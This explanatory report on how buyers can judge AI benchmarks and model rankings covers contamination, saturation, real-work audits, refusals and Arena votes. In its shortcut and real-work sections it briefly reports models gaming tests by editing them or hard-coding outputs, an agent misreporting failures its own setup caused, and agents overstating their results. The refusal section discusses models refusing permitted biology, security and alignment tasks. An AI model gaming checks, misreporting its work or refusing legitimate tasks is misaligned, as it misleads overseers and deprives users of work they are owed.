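Vendors train models on internet text that often includes benchmark questions, sometimes with the answers. A model trained on these questions is called contaminated, and it scores higher on them than on equally hard questions that weren't in its training data. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they look for this difference in scores.

The cleanest method is to test the model on questions written after it was trained. Epoch AI did something similar with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that is nearly a decade old and features heavily in models' training data. Its researchers also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest difficulty and 35% at the sequel's. The comparison is rough because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best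 human players win about 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Still, a model that depended on memorised strategies would probably have done worse on the new game.

If the questions have dates, an evaluator can compare a model's score on questions published before its training data ends with its score on later ones. Suppose a model whose training data ends in January solves 80% of the earlier problems and 60% of the later ones. The later problems may be harder. To check, the evaluator can run an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If it solves 55% of both, the two sets are about equally hard, and the newer model's 20-point drop probably reflects contamination. Zhu's audit of his price index relied on a related comparison, between equally capable models from different years.

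A third method is to rewrite questions without changing what they test, such as by changing names and numbers. A model that has memorised the original will often fail the new version. But a score can also change for other reasons. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*, changed only the length of the answer options in MMLU. The score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, rose from 60 to as high as 89 in some versions and fell to as low as 36 in others. Option length was evidently affecting the model's answers, which is a weakness but not a sign that it was trained on the test questions. A fall after rewriting is good evidence of contamination only if other models of similar ability don't fall as far.

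Evaluators can also ask a model to recite the benchmark. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that had been standard in launch announcements. OpenAI had created this version in 2024 by having software engineers select 500 of the better tasks from an earlier benchmark. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model reads the report or request and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model has not seen.

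OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorised material. All three had memorised at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the problem and the fix from a task's ID number alone.

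If a model can recite a fix, the fix was in its training data, but the model might have solved the task without it. Tasks that were nearly impossible without inside knowledge provide stronger evidence that a model relied on memory. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required specific details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for entire features it didn't mention. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes.

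The faults also limit how high a model can score without inside knowledge of the tasks. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so the limit is roughly 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. If a later model scored 90%, its score would reflect memory at least as much as skill.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score, so a buyer can't correct for it. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. SWE-bench Pro has also had faults, and the study of effort settings by Sun and colleagues used a corrected version.

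### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum and the remaining differences are too small to tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on each, and compared the gap with the standard error (SE) that they would expect for a test with n questions:

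SE = √([s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models have identical scores, and it approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

The share would be lower with an ordinary standard error, which divides by n instead of √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 91%. The index is 0.78, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With the ordinary formula the index is 0.007, and the first model's lead over the fifth is statistically significant by a standard test. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. They report that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, out of five, when n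 is used instead, although their order from most to least saturated changes little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate first than about how many have done so.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Tests with more questions were less saturated, as expected, because they can detect smaller differences. Benchmarks assembled by experts were also less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

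The study detected no difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks. If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, private benchmarks should last longer. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a very large benefit from keeping questions private. For instance, if two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

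Even so, benchmarks would probably saturate without any leaks. As models improve, some tests become easy for them. Vendors can also train models on new material that resembles a well-known test without having seen its questions. A private test protects against memorised answers, which makes its scores more trustworthy, but it can become too easy as fast as any other test.

Buyers can spot many worn-out tests without calculating an index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and the original version of Humanity's Last Exam among its "legacy" evaluations. Artificial Analysis may retire a test for other reasons, such as the release of a better version, but a launch announcement that relies mainly on legacy tests gives little evidence of how the new model compares with its current rivals.

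### Shortcuts

An automatic scorer usually checks something simpler than the task, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. An agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. In October, Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

A shortcut and a real solution get the same score, so evaluators have to read the records of individual runs to tell them apart. A benchmark that publishes those records is easier to trust than one that publishes only totals. Shortcuts can also distort a ranking more than wrong keys do, because the model that cheats most gains most. (Work can also pass the tests honestly and still be unusable, which is a different problem.)

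### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A benchmark can lack it even if the answer key is perfect, no questions have leaked and models still have plenty of room to score higher. For example, a model that passes a medical exam may not be ready to work as a doctor. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* points out that exams cover only a small part of what doctors do.

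*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to the project's web page at the Oxford Internet Institute, about half were meant to measure something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and agreed definition. Only half came with an argument that they measured what they were supposed to, and 38% reused material from existing tests or exams, which may not suit the new purpose and is more likely to be in the training data. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so some of the reported wins could be due to chance.

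A test can work well even if its authors never explained why, so these gaps don't prove that half of all benchmarks are invalid. But they do mean that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents, and a buyer should read a few of the tasks. In FrontierMath, for instance, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. The model can run code while it works, and the scorer checks only the final result. This fairly tests whether a model can work out the answer to a very hard problem. A mathematician who needs proofs would learn less from it, because a model can get full marks with a gap in its argument.

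Benchmark developers also have reasons not to fix such problems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and found that record scores often take priority over other concerns because of commercial and competitive pressures. A harder or more realistic test is expensive to build and gives vendors lower scores to advertise.

### Published reviews, and what a ranking is still worth

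In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing Benchmark Reviews, which label other people's benchmarks "Verified", "Flawed" or "not enough information". In the batch that Mantell and Stewart announced on 23 October, one benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed and four didn't have enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are, especially since they weren't chosen at random. The reviews are more useful for looking up a particular test. A benchmark without enough information for a verdict deserves caution too, because outsiders can't check it. Epoch AI's own benchmark, FrontierMath, also had errors, which shows that competent and well-funded developers can produce faulty tests.

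Flawed benchmarks can still be useful because model rankings hold up much better than scores, according to Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, an image recognition test that researchers had reused for years. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

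Hardt is more cautious about language models, because some vendors train their models more than others for particular kinds of test. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions can outscore a more capable one that wasn't. He and his colleagues have proposed training every model on the same practice material before the test, and found that rankings from different benchmarks then agree much more closely. Researchers can do this with open-weight models, but a buyer comparing commercial models usually can't.

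The audits of FrontierMath and the medical questions support Hardt's view, while GSM8K is a case where it fails. Buyers can put some trust in a ranking if the gaps between models are large and several unrelated benchmarks give a similar order. They can then use it to choose which models to try first, but it doesn't show whether the best one will succeed on 60% or 90% of their tasks, and they need that number to work out the cost per success.

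## Why high scores may not mean usable work

A model's success rate on even a sound benchmark may be higher than a buyer would see, because the benchmark's scorer can accept work that an employer or client would send back. Several groups have therefore graded models' work by the standards they apply to people's work.

### Epoch AI's own office work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early attempt to have AI agents do real work on their own. Researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get agents to complete it. The agents failed all three.

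In October 2026, Epoch published a larger version, the first of its Epoch Automation Reports. As Stewart describes, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work.

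*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model that met 100%. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A piece of work also has to meet all its important requirements at once. Suppose a report has 20 requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

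| Average rubric score | Reports that meet all 20 requirements |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Most reports still need repair after the score rises from 65% to 90%. Most become usable only over the last few points before 100%. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same reports, so the share of flawless reports would be higher than in the table, but the pattern would be similar.

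Some mistakes also matter far more than others. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, even though its own setup had caused them. A manager who read only the write-up would have been misled about those models, even if Astra had met the other requirements well.

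The failure on the graphic design task was less dangerous. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it crammed so much information into its graph that the point was hard to see. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models and published the results on 17 November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. A week before these results came out, Stewart reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points on Epoch's general capabilities index. That was eight points above Fable 5.1's October score, although Epoch changed the index's statistical method in between. So the two models at the top of the index still couldn't do Epoch's work unaided. But a pass-or-fail verdict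 can hide a lot of progress, as the 20-requirement example shows.

The eleven tasks all come from Epoch, a small research organisation, so they can't represent office work in general. Epoch's staff know what good work looks like there, but they also had a stake in the result, because they were judging models that might replace them.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified accepts a code change if it passes automated tests. In real software projects, people called maintainers review each proposed change (a patch) and decide whether to add it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards.

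Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated tests had passed 265 of them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years ago, but they weren't told which patches came from people. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers approve 34% of the time therefore gets a scaled score of 50%.

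After scaling, the maintainers still rejected roughly half the patches that had passed the tests. The next table gives the gap between the two standards in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Models and method | Test score minus maintainers' score | Yearly gain in test score minus yearly gain in maintainers' score |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, scaled | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
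| Only models that led the field at release, scaled | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| All five models, unscaled | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |

The first column is strong evidence that test scores overstate how much code a project would accept, but the second is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores seemed to rise faster than the test scores.

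The unscaled gap may be more relevant to a buyer. If a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, maintainers as strict as these would accept about 25 of them. The scaled figure, about 36, compares the model with people whose patches face the same reviewers. It also depends on the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which has a margin of error of about 13 points either way because it is based on only 47 patches. METR's standard errors leave out this uncertainty.

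The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The Decoder stressed that many rejections were for functional errors like these, not for style. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were code that worked but was poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

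METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after getting the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The review was lenient in one respect, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which a real project would often require. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so buyers can't use the 24-point gap to estimate how often maintainers would reject patches from Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

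### GDPx and the problem of refusals

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released the GDPx benchmark on 1 November 2026. The firm worked with 14 specialised data companies to make the benchmark's 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. It chose fields where it expects the strongest models to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

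The best model on release day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12%. Less than four weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The best model outside OpenAI and Anthropic was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 10.9%.

If every task counts equally and is marked either solved or unsolved, Astra solved about 40 tasks and Fable about 34. The standard error of each score is then between 2.5 and 3 points, about as large as the gap, so Fable could easily come first on a different set of 206 tasks. Results also differ widely between fields, which the total doesn't show. Kan and colleagues describe Astra, the overall leader, as bad at software engineering.

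Some models also lost points because they didn't attempt every task. Vendors add programs called safety classifiers to block dangerous requests, and on GDPx these sometimes stopped a model from working on cybersecurity, biology or AI alignment. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refused more often.

The way a benchmark counts refusals can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models, Hazel and Rowan, are given the same 100 tasks. Hazel refuses 30 and solves 28 of the other 70. Rowan attempts all 100 and solves 32, including 25 of the 70 that Hazel attempted. Rowan scores higher if refusals count as failures (32% to 28%), but Hazel scores higher on the 70 tasks that both attempted (40% to 36%).

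Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that leaves out the three affected fields. It also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main ranking requires a complete solution. An OpenAI model leads both rankings. The second ranking makes both changes at once, so a model may have moved up because of partial credit rather than because it had refused a lot.

They consider either ranking defensible. A model that refuses biology tasks is less useful to a biologist, but penalising caution seems unfair if the aim is to measure intelligence. Buyers usually care about usefulness, so they should count refusals only on the kinds of work they plan to do. A drug company would use the main ranking's biology results, refusals included. A law firm has little reason to count refusals to work on viruses. A security company with special access to a version with fewer safeguards would need scores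 for that version.

Users see a refusal at once and can give the job to another model or a person, while a wrong answer can go unnoticed for months. A benchmark that scores both as zero hides this difference, so separate counts of solved, failed and refused tasks are helpful. The refusal count should include both requests that the model declines and those that a classifier blocks. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but that the model itself now refuses tasks that the older classifiers blocked.

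### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from how benchmark developers choose tasks. Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so they prefer tasks that a program can mark, such as a calculation or a bug with a known fix. Vendors also find it easier to train models on such tasks. In Epoch's test, the leading models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on open-ended work that required judgement. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) graded 40 whole projects against rubrics and likewise found that most recent models did well on structured tasks. A benchmark that consists mostly of such tasks will overstate how well a model does at a job that also includes other work.

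Benchmark questions also tend to state the task clearly and include all the information the model needs. At work, people often have to find the relevant facts and notice problems that nobody mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this with 50 simulated tax jobs involving 1,789 files. In one, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the rule requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale.

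A scorer that checked only whether the agent answered her question would give it full marks. A good tax adviser would also have told her about the deadline, because property sales often run late. Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it benefits from finding weaknesses in their models, but anyone who knows the tax rule can see what is wrong with this answer.

Automated tests also don't measure some qualities that matter after delivery. As AI Beat (2026) points out, a patch can pass even if it is brittle or changes files it shouldn't touch. It may also include new tests that wouldn't catch the same bug if it returned. The next programmer to work on that code has to deal with these faults. In June 2026, the software company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to count such faults in the score. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building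 its tasks, and each task has a rubric by the project's own maintainer. This makes FrontierCode a better guide than SWE-bench Verified to whether a project would accept the code, though a company with different standards could still disagree with the rubrics.

Averages can also make a serious error look minor. If a contract summary meets 19 of 20 requirements but names the wrong party as liable, it still scores 95%. A benchmark can avoid this by failing the whole job for any serious mistake. ORGWorld, a benchmark of 56 simulated companies, applies this rule to entire nine-hour workdays. An agent has to handle routine requests and longer projects using nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues, and new tasks can arrive during the day. It passes only if it fulfils every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents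 Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

Fable 5.2's 69.6% is a much better result than the 65% in Epoch's October test, because it counts complete days of work, while Epoch's figure counts individual requirements. The tasks were different too. Software checks decided whether an ORGWorld day passed, so the score may reflect little of the judgement and taste that Epoch was looking for.

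The last cause is the time people spend checking and repairing the work. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours to write, and a model produces a draft that meets 65% of the requirements. The analyst needs two hours to find the faults. If the missing 35% takes 35% of the original time, repairs take 3.5 hours and the model saves 4.5 hours. But if the missing parts are the hard ones, which take eight of the ten hours, the model saves no time. The formula for cost per finished task includes checking time, but it is based on a person redoing failed work from scratch. A buyer who plans to repair drafts should therefore measure repair time separately.

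In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, although the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's later patch study offers a partial explanation, because developers may still have to fix or replace a patch that passes the tests. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply.

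Agents' own reports aren't a safe substitute for checking their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Owen and Bye tested whether agents could invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best results reached 15% of the improvement in the paper.

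Better models can also make checking harder. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the model's work was often as good as an expert's and wrote that its remaining weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. Anyone can check whether a citation exists, but a reviewer has to know how to run an experiment to notice that its token budget is wrong. With a stronger model, a company may therefore need fewer hours of checking but more expensive reviewers.

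### Progress on hard tests, and ordinary jobs

Newer models are nevertheless getting better at realistic work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. When the benchmark was released, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later figures of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is two versions older than Fable 5.2. The newer agents also ran in a better harness, which probably explains some of the gain.

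The top score on GDPx also rose by more than half in its first month. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

That removal also affects how to read the 65%. If evaluators drop each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, no matter how much of the organisation's work models have taken over. Ho's three tasks had a similar bias, because he chose work that should be relatively difficult for AI. Such tests are useful for tracking the best models, but their averages are a poor guide to the share of all office work that a model can do.

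GDPx is also hard on purpose, so that future models have room to improve. Kan and colleagues note that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. A score of 19.3% doesn't mean that the model will fail four times out of five on a company's routine spreadsheets.

Results on ordinary programming are much better. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 realistic tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Fable 5.1, whose work Epoch would have sent back, succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, or $1.29 per success. Claude Opus 5 also succeeded 58 times but cost $120, or $2.07 per success, even though its list price was half that of Fable 5.1. Because the test had only 21 tasks, the success rate on other Rails work could be noticeably higher or lower. Passing these tasks also doesn't guarantee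 that a maintainer would like the code.

For easy jobs, the strongest model may not be worth its price. Mowshowitz judged that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommended Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5.5. A buyer with mostly routine work could therefore pay double per token for little improvement.

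## What quick trials, reviews and public votes can show

Tests like Epoch AI's take time to run, but buyers often want an answer in the week a model comes out. In those first days, most people rely on their own quick trials, reviews by users with early access, and websites where the public votes for the better of two answers.

### Trying a new model yourself

Many people keep a few favourite prompts, such as an awkward email or a question from their own field, and send them to every new model. They know what a good answer looks like, so they soon notice if the model is slow or wordy, or refuses a reasonable request. But one answer per prompt is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose the new model gets a question right 70% of the time and the old one 50%. If each answers once, the new model looks better only 35% of the time, the two look equal 50% of the time, and the old one looks better 15%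 of the time.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison has a well-known personal test for new models. He asks each one to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a format that describes pictures in code, so a language model can draw by writing text. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) recalls that for the first year, better models drew better pelicans with surprising consistency. That link has since mostly disappeared. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although Willison doesn't think it is as good a model as Fable. The prompt also can't test how reliably a model uses tools in a long conversation, which he thinks matters most now.

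Willison still runs the pelican test because even one drawing can reveal a model's costs and behavior. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 13,241 thinking tokens to produce a drawing of 3,417 tokens, at a total cost of 25 cents. Moonshot also charged for 95 input tokens, while OpenAI's tokenizer counts only 10 in the same prompt, so Moonshot may be adding about 85 tokens of hidden instructions. Willison ran the prompt at several effort levels for *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's low-effort pelican cost 9.55 cents, and he preferred it to every pelican that GPT-5.6 Sol drew at any level.

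Vendors could also train their models on a famous prompt. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, looked for signs of this by combining eight animals with six vehicles and having seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times. A model judge scored the drawings, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd. Because some combinations are harder to draw than others, Castillo adjusted for difficulty, then checked whether any vendor did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two together. Of the 21 results, for seven vendors on three measures, only Google's on bicycles was statistically significant by the usual test, and chance alone would produce about one such result. But the adjustment compares each vendor with the average vendor, so it would miss training that all seven had done equally.

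You can avoid the problem by using a less famous prompt. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a website that Tom Gally paid for and Claude Fable 5.1 built, offers thirty, including an octopus operating a pipe organ. GPT-6 Astra drew the octopus in 2 minutes 19 seconds for 37 cents, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max took over 12 minutes and cost 20 cents. A user waiting for the result may prefer to pay the extra 17 cents and save about ten minutes.

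Some people save the tasks that their last model failed and try them on the next one. A success is good news, because the task matters to the user and the old model failed it, but the success may also be luck. If the old model failed 20 tasks once and would solve 40% of them on a second try, rerunning it would "fix" eight, so the old model should get a second try alongside the new one. Testing only old failures also misses tasks that the old model handled well and the new one gets wrong.

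A week of ordinary work is the best of these trials for finding out whether a model fits the job. It shows how often the model needs correcting, whether it works with the company's software, and how much it costs to use. But people tend to give a new tool more attention, and they may write longer instructions or choose more interesting tasks, then credit the model with the improvement. The new model can also seem worse than it is if their old prompts contain workarounds for the old model's quirks. One remedy is to have a colleague switch between the two models at random, with the same instructions, and reveal which was which only at the end of the week.

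### Two reviews with early access

Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reviewed GPT-6 Astra on launch day after using more than 20 billion tokens on its own projects. The reviewers had Astra build a dozen tools, four of which replaced paid software, and train a program to play a complicated board game. They also used it to sort out personal finances, which they say saved tens of thousands of dollars. They were most impressed by Astra's ability to manage an engineering project, which a benchmark score doesn't describe well. Astra could start 20 to 50 other agents, watch their progress and stop runs, and it kept track of the work over billions of tokens.

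The reviewers put the cost at about $6 an hour, because Astra generated 33 tokens per second at $50 per million (33 × 3,600 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $5.94). That covers only one agent's output, and they warn that running agents in parallel costs much more. Fifty agents at the same speed would cost almost $300 an hour, not counting input tokens.

The review describes finished projects but gives no success rate. The reviewers write that the experience made them far more ambitious, so some of the results may come from requests they had never made of an older model. They expect similar methods to work with other leading models from late 2026. The review is therefore good evidence that Astra can do this kind of work, but weak evidence that it is better at it than Fable.

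Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a wider range of jobs before its release. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights, a knob and a joystick into a games console. Apparently there are no public instructions for this, so Fable read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked the first time. He also asked for a business that would make $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, then read public agendas from 201 local governments for it. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had come up with this plan. But he stopped before launching the newsletter, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run the business.

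The most revealing job was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and make it fun. Fable's first version was accurate but dull, with fifteen weeks of web pages and tests. Its next attempt was a childish game that involved ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Neither Mollick nor the other AI models he used for checking found any major factual errors.

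Early access affects what such reviews can tell a buyer. Latent Space was doing similar work with Fable and Grok, but admits that it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had the most generous trial limits. Even if all 20 billion tokens had been cached input, the cheapest kind, they would have cost $20,000 at Astra's list price. Few buyers would pay that much to experiment, so few will find as many surprising successes. The reviewers also measured Astra's speed on a preview service and warned that the speed might change after launch. Mollick asked Fable for "the most impressive thing" he could share on launch day, which is a request for its best work rather than its typical work, though he also described the bells.

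### How votes become ratings

Preference votes collect judgments from thousands of strangers instead of a few reviewers. On Arena, previously called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By 22 November 2026, its text ranking included 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and predicts that:

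P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in 75% of votes. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to ratings on a logarithmic scale. With ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ on the usual scale, the same formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the ranking for 16 to 22 November, in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Claude Opus 5.5 came fifth with 1506. With a 21-point gap, the top model would beat the fifth in about 53 of 100 votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(−21/400)) is 0.53. It would beat the 30th model, GLM 5.3, in only about 56 of 100.

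| Rating gap | Votes the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |

A win rate of 53% can mean that people slightly prefer one model for everything. It can also mean that the two models are equally good on 94% of prompts and one always wins on the other 6%. A buyer whose work falls within that 6% would see a large difference between the models despite the nearly even win rate.

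Small gaps in score may also be due to chance, so Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose scores have a lower limit above its own upper limit. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh with a score of 1503 ± 9, so its upper limit was 1512. Only two models had lower limits above that, so Fable could have been third.

### Why votes and benchmarks disagree

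Text votes can rank models very differently from benchmarks. In *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, Souissi (2026) found that in early November GPT-6 Astra was third on Artificial Analysis' index and 36th in Arena's text votes. Meta's Muse Wonder was eighth on the index and third in the votes. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out later that month, Artificial Analysis placed it second, behind Fable 5.2. In the text votes for 16 to 22 November, Fable 5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

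One likely reason is that many of the prompts are easy. Arena describes its text ranking as a test of everyday chat, and if both models answer a simple question correctly, the voter has to choose on style. The models differ more on harder work. Fable 5.2 came first in Arena's ranking for web pages and scored 27.4% in its ranking for agents, well ahead of Opus 5.5 at 19.1%.

This makes the text votes useful to someone who wants a cheap model for simple questions. Gemini 4 Neon costs $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, less than a fifth of Fable 5.2's prices, and it scored ten points higher. Voters evidently saw no benefit from the more expensive one in everyday chat. The other two rankings are more relevant to a software company.

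Votes also have biases unrelated to answer quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two in battles that start partway through a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. It corrects for writing style in a similar way, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides as open-source code.

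### Llama 4 and The Leaderboard Illusion

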